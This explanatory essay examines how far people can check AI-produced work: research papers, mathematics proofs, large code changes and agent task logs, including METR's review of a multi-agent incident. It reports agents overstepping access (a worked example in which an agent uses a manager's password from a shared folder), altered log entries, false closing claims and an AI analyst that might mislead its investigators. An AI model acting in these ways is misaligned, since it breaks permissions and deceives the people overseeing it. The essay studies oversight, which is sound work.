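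A claim-by-claim check would have missed most of this. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The agents went wrong in choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The literature reviews impressed both authors, although the agents' papers cited far fewer works than the authors' own (36 against 69, and 16 against 52).

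AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents treated them all as similarly important and responded by adding caveats. The experts' main contribution here was to identify which faults were fatal.

The design has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen his own way to answer the question. In a side comment that he said he would not put in a review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Each paper got only one written review, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured, and no human-written papers were graded for comparison. The study covers only two papers, and its core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

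Ordinary peer review is hardly a more reliable standard. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The rejections by Nguyen and Africa are convincing mainly because they name specific faults that other experts can check, but the exact scores deserve less trust.

### More proofs than mathematicians can read

Experts can spend days on two papers, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

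If a specialist spent one eight-hour day on each manuscript, the set would take 5,776 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A day is also very little time for a research proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, nine mathematicians signed a 19-page companion paper on one proof, an OpenAI model's May 2026 solution to a famous geometry problem. Assigning nine mathematicians to each of the 372 groups of results would require more than 3,300 assignments, and only a few people may be qualified for each.

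Even choosing what to read takes effort. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and considered seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found it overwhelming just to go through OpenAI's roughly 40-page list of summaries.

Poor writing makes the shortage of readers worse. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. OpenAI can't learn from that response whether the proof is correct.

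OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody has examined all the others, or a random sample of them, with the same care.

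A confident tone does not replace that examination. In First Proof, an earlier test with ten research-level problems, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI entered its own attempts and later accepted that one it had been confident in was wrong.

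In late November, Infobae still described the release as a mix of possible advances and unchecked results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Without them, readers see only the attempts OpenAI considered worth publishing.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

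Some of these proofs don't need a human to check every step because they are written in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify each one. About 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a step, Lean provisionally accepts the gap and flags it. OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that their Lean files contained no such gaps.

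For a result like this, a mathematician still has to check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript, but no longer has to search the proof for mistakes such as a sign error. Suppose the claim is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version covers only numbers that are both even and odd. Lean will accept a proof because no such numbers exist. Real mismatches are subtler and may lie in a definition that the theorem uses.

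She also has to find out whether the result is new. Experts who read the August manuscripts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, according to Scientific American. In an earlier case, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a well-known website. GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The website called a problem "open" if its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. Lean could have confirmed every one of those proofs without revealing that the problems had already been solved.

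People also need to judge whether a result matters and whether other mathematicians can learn from the proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports concern about both.

The time saved also depends on how many results have a formal proof. If a mathematician needs one hour to check what a theorem says and 40 hours to check its proof, having Lean proofs for 42% of the manuscripts reduces the total work by only 41%, from about 29,600 hours to 17,500. Nearly all the remaining work is on the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. Mathematicians could then have started with the results that took the least time to check.

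## Reviewing large code changes

Most software has no counterpart to a Lean proof. Programmers check it with automatic tests and *code review*, in which a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared code. On sites such as GitHub, the author submits the change as a *pull request*, and if the reviewer approves it, the team *merges* it.

The reviewer sees a *diff*, which lists the changed files and marks the added and deleted lines, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. The files usually appear in alphabetical order.

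Suppose an AI agent edits the transport office's scheduling software. In the file "battery", it changes a function to report a bus's remaining range in kilometres instead of miles. The new line works as intended, but another file, "timetable", still assigns a bus to a 40-mile route whenever the function returns 40 or more. A bus with 50 kilometres left (31 miles) sets off and runs out of charge. This resembles a cross-passage error in a report, except that the agent didn't change "timetable", so the diff leaves it out. The reviewer will find the fault only if she looks for other files that use the function.

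### How much to read at once

Limits on the size of a review go back to Michael Fagan's 1976 study at IBM. According to *Five Types of Review*, he tried many variations and arrived at a formal procedure, called an *inspection*, for reviewing up to 250 lines of code at a time.

The usual advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It comes from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing system for ten months, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change was longer than 200 lines or when they read quickly.

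Smart Bear, which sold the review software that Cisco used, published the study. Its founder, Jason Cohen, wrote the book that contains the full account and discussed the study in an interview with Dr. Dobb's. The study's measure is a bigger problem than this commercial interest. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study could measure defects found per line but not the share of defects found. It therefore can't support the claim in some popular advice that reviewers who keep to the limits will catch 70 to 90% of defects.

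The measure also makes fast reviews look worse automatically, because

defects found per line = defects found per hour / lines read per hour

Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* reports that the study found a roughly constant number of defects per hour, whatever the size of the change. AgileConnection gives the figure as around 15. A reviewer who finds 15 defects in an hour has found 75 defects per 1,000 lines if she read 200 lines, but only 15 per 1,000 if she read 1,000.

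The advice may still be sound. If the longer change contains five times as many defects, a reviewer who spends only an hour on it misses many more of them. That is a reason to allow more time for long changes, but it doesn't make 200 lines a natural boundary.

Conley notes other weaknesses. The defect counts came from a sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects, and there was no control group. The study also counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, a definition that covers a lot of tidying. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from other reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify, which is useful, but a reviewer could find a dozen such defects and still miss the fault in the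 timetable.

Evidence from Google, often cited in favour of small changes, shows that they get through review quickly, but not that reviewers catch more of the defects. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Greiler's *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* reports that small changes get through review within an hour and larger ones within five hours, and that one approval is generally enough.

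### Working memory and file order

Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of size. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, mostly professional developers, each review one small change and two larger ones. Reviewers performed significantly better on small changes, according to a summary in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. Because everyone reviewed both sizes, differences between reviewers probably don't explain the result, but the changes may also have differed in ways other than size.

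Working memory is a plausible reason. It seems to help reviewers find defects like the one in the range function, which they can identify only by looking at separate places in the code. In a larger change, they have more such places to keep in mind.

The order of the files matters too. According to slides by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers begin with the first file on the screen in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves are to the next file in the list. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) analysed comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments, even after allowing for differences such as the number of lines added.

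Comments measure attention, but a reviewer can comment on a file without finding its defects. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they swapped the positions of two files with defects. Position made no difference for one type of defect. For the other, the odds of finding the defect were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If 60% of reviewers find a defect in the first file, 64% lower odds mean that about 35% find it in the last. The vigilance decrement may contribute, and so may having more to remember by the last file. If the agent had changed "timetable", alphabetical order would still put it near the end.

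### Splitting and reordering a change

An agent could split a 1,200-line change into six changes of 200 lines, but a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would still need three hours to read them all. If each part has to wait for the previous one and takes an hour to get through review, the whole change takes six hours, compared with five for a single large change at Google. Splitting can also hide a fault if one reviewer gets the range function and another gets the timetable, just as dividing a report's pages can.

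Separating unrelated edits is more promising. Suppose the agent renames a variable in 800 places and rewrites 12 lines of the range function in the same pull request. If it submits the renaming separately, a program can check that nothing else changed, and the reviewer can spend her time on the 12 lines. But someone has to separate the edits correctly and test each part, and some edits don't work without each other.

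A tool could also sort files by dependency, so that the reviewer reads the range function just before the code that uses it, which should help her compare the two. But some file would still come last, and the tool would have to add unchanged files such as "timetable" to reveal this fault. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for other orders in reviewers' behaviour on GitHub, such as starting with the file that changed most. That order directs early attention to the biggest edit, which is often not the most dangerous.

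A reviewer can read the tests first to learn what the code is supposed to do. According to Bacchelli, developers tend to regard test code as less important than the code it tests, so reading the tests first would at least give them some early attention. But an agent that wrongly assumes a timetable uses kilometres may write tests with the same assumption.

Reading the design first lets a reviewer reject a bad approach before spending hours on the details, though they then have to check that the code follows the design. Some evidence supports starting with an overview of the code itself. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers who spent longer scanning all the code before examining individual lines found defects faster. Such a scan is easy when the code fits on a few screens but takes substantial work when a change spans hundreds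 of files.

### A company that doubled its output

None of these remedies gives reviewers more time to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

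| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical pull request stayed far below 200 lines, so reviewers were mostly within the Cisco limit on size. Their difficulty was the total amount of code, as the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the mandate and 12,500 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would take 31 hours instead of 13.

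The percentages understate how much code no human read. If 11% of pull requests had no human review before the volume tripled and 32% had none afterwards, the number without human review rose about ninefold. Throughout the period, humans approved roughly half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading, but the data don't show which.

He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging or closing and drew about 9% more human comments, but they did not need more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a different result from 278,790 review conversations, with 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Both results suggest that people who do review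 AI-written code find it at least as demanding as human-written code.

These results come from one company that had unlimited budgets for AI tools and chose its own pace of adoption. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less dramatic evidence from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it. Human comments per 1,000 lines also declined, which could mean that reviewers paid less attention.

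### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality despite the thinner review. They describe the *merge rate*, the share of pull requests that the team accepts, as essentially flat, but they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality when the review itself has changed, because a team that approved everything unread would have a merge rate of 100%.

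A *revert* undoes an earlier change, so it is better evidence that something went wrong. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. But someone has to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. In simple terms,

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those that someone reverts

The revert rate can stay at 1% while the share of changes with a serious fault doubles from 2% to 4%, if the team reverts a quarter of the faulty changes instead of half. Developers who have read less of the code might well be slower to trace a fault.

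He and his colleagues therefore also looked at repairs. Within a week of an AI-authored change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other changes. But authors were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. These results are reasonable evidence against a large increase in obvious faults. They don't cover undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to modify in two years.

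### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript that Anthropic owns. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The change he merged in May 2026 added 1,009,272 lines, more than anyone could have read in that time. At 400 lines an hour, reading the original code once would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, and reading the added lines would take about 2,500 hours. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and reading that many would take more than three hours.

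Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so they could run unchanged on the new version. He merged the code after confirming that every test passed on six platforms and that none were skipped. Rust's compiler also rejects some memory errors that Zig allows.

At least two other instances of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" himself beside the original. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting each occurrence by hand.

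The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that worked before. That is impressively few for a million lines, but the surviving-error formula implies that a change this long almost certainly contains others that nobody has found. By July the new version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the program. Heavy use exposes common faults quickly, but rare ones take longer to appear.

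Reading every line would not necessarily have prevented the regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the version it builds for users. A reviewer comparing the two files would have seen nearly identical lines, and the version that developers test with worked correctly. In another case, an attentive reader could have caught the regression from a single passage, because Claude had set a limit to 64 where the original used up to 2,048, and a comment beside it marked the number as a placeholder.

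Sumner did not need a full reading because the old program defined what the new one should do. Few changes come with such a reference answer. If the transport office asks an agent for a new scheduling feature, the office's existing tests may not cover sending out a bus with 50 kilometres left.

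## Reading the records of multi-step AI tasks

Sumner's tests checked the finished program, not the steps Claude took to write it. To judge the steps, someone has to read the *task record*, the log of what an AI agent did. It contains the instructions, the agent's messages, each call to a tool such as a search engine or a file reader, and what the tool returned. Some records also include the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. *OSReward* (2026), a collection of records from agents that operate computers, pairs a screenshot with the agent's thought and action at every step.

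*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 records of agents that looked up answers on the web or repaired software. The software records averaged 33 logged operations and 617,000 tokens, and the longest web record had 7.5 million tokens. An average software record would take more than 30 hours to read word for word, but annotators needed about 40 minutes. Much of a log is repetition, because it often stores the model's full input at each call, including the earlier steps. If each of 33 steps adds 1,000 tokens and every call logs the whole history, the file contains 1,000 × (33 × 34)/2 = 561,000 tokens, of which only 33,000 are new.

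### What a correct result leaves open

A reader may want to know whether the task succeeded, which step caused a failure, or whether the agent did anything it should not have along the way. A correct final result shows only that the task succeeded. An agent can reach the right number by a lucky guess or by opening a file without permission. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling records step by step, gives the example of a run that ended with the right answer after eight wasted search cycles and a verification that the agent's own reasoning contradicted.

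In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts judged more than 1,300 records of web agents and decided separately whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had caused unintended side effects, and whether it had repeated actions needlessly. Even deciding success took some judgment, and programs that applied fixed rules rejected many runs that the experts accepted, which made some agents look worse than they were. Yang and colleagues found that agents' closing messages often contain false or unsupported claims, so reading those messages is no substitute for reviewing the record.

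How to read the record depends on the question. To check whether the task succeeded, a reader can go straight to the end. To find the cause of a failure, she can start where the failure appeared and work backwards. To find a forbidden action, she has to check every step, because the action may not have led to any failure.

### Eight steps and three labels

Suppose the transport office asks an agent to work out how many chargers a depot needs and enter the order in the budget. The depot has 60 buses, 36 of them electric, and room for 15 chargers.

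| Step | What the agent does | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to look up the number of electric buses and the capacity of a charger | Sound |
| 2 | Opens last year's fleet file, notices the date and closes it | Harmless mistake |
| 3 | Opens this year's file and takes the total of 60 buses for the number of electric ones | Misreads the file |
| 4 | Reads in the manual that one charger serves three buses a night | Correct |
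| 5 | Cannot open the budget, so uses a manager's password from a shared folder | Not allowed |
| 6 | Divides 60 by 3 and gets 20 chargers | Correct arithmetic on a wrong number |
| 7 | Repeats the division and notes that the result is verified | Fails to check the number of buses |
| 8 | Enters 20 chargers, and the budget program rejects the order because only 15 fit | The failure appears |

The first wrong step is step 2, but it did no damage. The failure became visible at step 8, when the budget program correctly rejected the order. The *decisive step* is step 3, because if the agent had used the correct figure of 36 buses, it would have ordered 12 chargers and the program would have accepted the order. If a reviewer labels step 2 or step 8 as decisive instead, a developer might tidy up the old files or loosen the budget program, and the agent would keep misreading tables.

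None of these labels points to step 5. If the agent had read the file correctly, the order would have gone through, but using the password would have been just as wrong.

A failure may also leave no visible sign. If the depot had room for 20 chargers, the program would have accepted the order and nothing in the record would look wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for systems of several agents, found that 75% of failures triggered no error message and could be seen only by inspecting the output by hand.

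### What makes a step decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive mistake by what would have happened without it. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Someone replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, leaves the earlier steps unchanged and adjusts the later ones. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(corrected run) = 0

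If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the charger record, steps 3 and 7 both qualify, since a proper check at step 7 would have caught the wrong number in time. Step 3 is the one that counts, although a developer might gain more by fixing step 7, because a better check would also catch other misreadings.

Zhang and colleagues' definition says that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that whoever corrects step 2 also repairs step 3, so the harmless mistake counts as decisive. A stricter test would let the agent itself continue from the corrected step. Because agents behave differently from run to run, this test would give a probability of success instead of a yes or no. A few runs are enough to show that a correction raises the success rate from 10% to 90%, but an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires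 about 390 runs of each version.

The annotators worked from a looser guideline, under which they were to pick the agent that had made the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent, with some room for subjectivity. Suppose one agent misreads the file at step 3 and another skips the check at step 7. An annotator who finds the skipped check more serious will choose step 7, while the formal definition gives step 3.

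### Stopping at the first error

Researchers had already labelled steps in a simpler setting, mathematics. For PRM800K, a collection that OpenAI released in 2023, people went through AI-written solutions one step at a time and stopped at the first error. This suits mathematics, because it is hard to say whether a later step is right if it builds on a false one. It also saves work. If each step of a 20-step solution has a 10% chance of being wrong, a labeller judges an average of

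(1 − 0.9²⁰) / 0.1 = 8.8

steps instead of 20. ProcessBench, a later collection, similarly asks for the earliest wrong step or confirmation that the whole solution is correct.

Stopping at the first error works less well for agents, which can recover from mistakes. In the charger record, a labeller who did this would mark step 2 and never reach the misread file or the password. Annotators for Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 575 operations, in 144 of the 148 records. If they had stopped at the first such operation in each record, they would have missed about three quarters of the 575.

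### How long annotation takes and how far people agree

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection, or about 27 minutes per record. Part of that time went on work outside the record, because if an agent had searched the web, an annotator had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The records ranged from 5 to 130 steps, but 126 of them had no more than 10, so the average is a poor guide to how long a 100-step record takes. For their most elaborate system, the researchers used only 30 of the tasks in one large set because that system's long logs were so hard to annotate.

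Each expert first labelled a third of the records alone and was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. The three then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, and checked one another's remaining labels. This probably removed some mistakes, but their consensus does not show how often three people working independently would choose the same step. The experts' confidence may also have been a poor guide to which labels needed discussion, as it was for the students who missed contradictions in short texts.

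Deshpande and colleagues had four annotators with software experience go through each record in order and note every error, with its type, its severity and the evidence for it. This took 30 minutes for a web record and 40 for a software record, and four rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. Unlike Zhang's experts, the annotators did not check information outside the record, which would have taken longer.

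Reviewers changed the labels on 5.6% of the operations they re-examined in software records and 5.3% in web records. Deshpande and colleagues take this as high agreement, but they report no kappa, and agreement is easier when most operations contain no error. If errors were as common in the reviewed records as in the whole collection, the 62 changes equal almost a fifth of the number of faulty operations in the reviewed records. Many changes concerned excessive use of a tool, where annotators have to decide how many repeated searches are too many.

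The annotators also rated each record for security, from 1 to 5. Every AI model that could process the records gave security ratings that correlated with theirs at 1.00, even one whose ratings of the agents' reliability correlated with people's at only 0.09. This is most likely because almost every record received the same security rating. If so, the collection doesn't show how well people or models notice unsafe actions.

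### Types of failure

MAST, a 2025 classification, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. Three annotators independently labelled 15 records and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high. But a type of failure that occurs in 5% of records has a 46% chance of being absent from a set of 15, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on rare types.

Agreement can be much lower on a single type of failure. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts had a kappa of 0.40 on whether cooperating agents had properly grounded what they told each other. One such failure is stating a count without confirming it. A reader can point to a wrong number, but before she marks a missing confirmation as a failure, she has to decide that the agents needed one.

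*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many records it takes to discover the types of failure. Its 3,211 failed runs contained 26 narrow types. Random samples of 50 runs recovered 81% of them on average, samples of 500 recovered 95%, and samples of 2,000 recovered 99%. Misreading a tool's output, roughly what happened at step 3, was among the types that took longest to appear. A team that reads 50 records can learn the broad kinds of failure but will probably miss some of the rare ones.

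*OSReward* used roughly 800 hours of human annotation. Three people judged each record, others reviewed their verdicts, and the team checked the hardest cases again. The team discarded records with unresolved quality problems instead of labeling them anyway. Discarding them makes the reference answers more reliable, but if those records were the hardest to judge, a judge will look more accurate on this collection than in ordinary use.

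Researchers mostly use such labels to test automatic judges. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the decisive step in only 14% of records, and accuracy fell close to zero on records of 93 to 130 steps. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a newer method found the step 23% to 38% of the time in one setting, on records of at most 10 steps. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists at least two more 2026 benchmarks for this task. All these scores measure agreement with the human label, so they can't show whether people also become less accurate as records get longer.

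Unreliable labels can still be useful in aggregate. Zhang's automatic methods were usually wrong about which step caused a failure, but all of them correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures across the records of one system. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but not to explain a particular failure.

### Six days with 1,300 records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI with the records of a security incident in July 2026. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators had about 1,300 task records, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each record were only one million tokens long, one person would need about 70,000 hours, or 35 working years, to read them all.

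The investigators read many of the messages and selected parts of many records, usually parts picked out by an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the model went through the whole set. It searched twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and rated the passages it found from 1 to 5. Text patterns sorted the messages into questions, results and other types. The model's reports ran to well over 1,000 pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

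The selection of records also affected what the investigators could learn. On their first two visits, they had about 285 records that OpenAI had chosen by searching for certain terms. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators substantially revised their report after OpenAI supplied a fuller set.

To test the fuller set, the model tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 is compatible with almost 5% of the activity being missing from the set. That claim also assumes the model traced the messages correctly.

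As with the lawyers' searches, precision was easier to check than recall. One search for a rare behaviour returned ten passages, of which the investigators considered three to six genuine, but they could not tell how many genuine cases it had missed. An early search for deception did not reveal that some records were inaccurate. In over 7% of the records, at least one entry shows a different command from the one that ran. The alterations the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out more successful ones that left no trace in the records.

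The investigators could not fully trust their AI reader either. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. They found errors in its analysis, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They still considered its help essential, because they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it.

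### What recorded reasoning adds

Readers can use the reasoning in a record to distinguish mistakes that look the same from the outside. At step 3, the charger agent may have written "the table lists 60 electric buses" or "all the buses must be electric by now". The first suggests that it misread a column, and the second that it assumed the answer without looking. Clearer column headings might prevent only the first mistake. At step 5, the reasoning might show whether the agent knew it was not allowed to use the password.

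But a model's actions don't necessarily follow from the reasoning it writes. In one record from Deshpande and colleagues, an agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the request. A model could also write a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway.

An agent's reasoning can also contain more explanations than a reader can choose between. For 100 of the agents in the July incident, METR had a model label the apparent reasons for one decision. The model labeled between three and four reasons per agent on average and marked one as primary. The investigators thought the two most common primary reasons were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the labels carefully.

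A researcher could test whether a sentence of reasoning mattered by changing or removing it and running the agent again from that point. If the charger agent uses the password in nine runs out of ten with or without the sentence "I need the budget to finish", that sentence probably did not drive the decision. This test requires access to the same model. METR's investigators could not query the main model involved in the incident, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either.

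## Highlights, critiques and digests that guide the reader

METR's investigators mostly read passages that GPT-5.6 Sol had picked out, so they could easily miss anything it left out. Any aid that directs a reader's attention has the same problem, whether it highlights sentences, writes criticisms or condenses a long record into a page.

Suppose a program goes through the bus report first and flags the claims it doubts. Let *a* be the share of the errors that it flags, *c* the share of those that the official confirms, and *u* the share of the unflagged errors that she finds herself. Then

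recall = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*u*

If the program flags 80% of the errors and she confirms 90% of those, she finds 72% of all the errors this way. How many more she finds depends on how carefully she still reads the unflagged claims.

| Errors the program flags | Recall if she finds 70% of the rest | Recall if she finds 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 74% |
| 40% | 78% | 42% |

An official who catches 70% of errors without help gains 16 percentage points from the better program if she reads as carefully as before, but only 4 if she hardly looks beyond the flags. If she reads that little with the weaker program, she does far worse than she would have done alone. Even careful reading may not be enough, since the program may miss the errors that are also hardest for her to catch.

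### Reviewers who stayed on the flagged lines

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, came close to measuring *u*. They planted 48 faults in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from ChatGPT reviews, which on average contained 42% of the planted faults.

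Both groups reported a median of 50% of the faults. If the aided developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments, they found only about 14% of the faults it had missed. If they kept 89% of them, as they did of its comments overall, they found about 22%. These estimates are rough because they combine an average with a median. The comments in the aided reviews covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 in the unaided reviews, which is consistent with these estimates. The aided developers reported more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

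In the remaining third, the developers received a review, supposedly written by a machine, that listed every planted fault. They usually reported all the faults but saved no time, apparently because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Since every comment was right, this part of the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected a wrong one.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted her own. Developers may not welcome this order. In a field experiment at a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred getting the AI's review up front to asking for help as they went.

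### Critiques that people check

OpenAI had tried written critiques on summaries two years earlier, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Labellers had to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (up to about 3,000 words). Half of the time, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writer had deliberately made hard to detect.

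Labellers found 45% of these planted flaws with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the aided critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones. But aided labellers wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

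CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. When contractors started from its comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

In the study, CriticGPT examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters were similarly harsh on only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the two figures don't show that critiques make a reader four times as likely to find a fault in a given answer.

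These models are obsolete, and today's would probably find many more of the bugs. The code was also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that spread across many lines or several files. CriticGPT could not have found the fault in the bus timetable, because it was in a file that the change did not include.

### Debates over a story the judge cannot read

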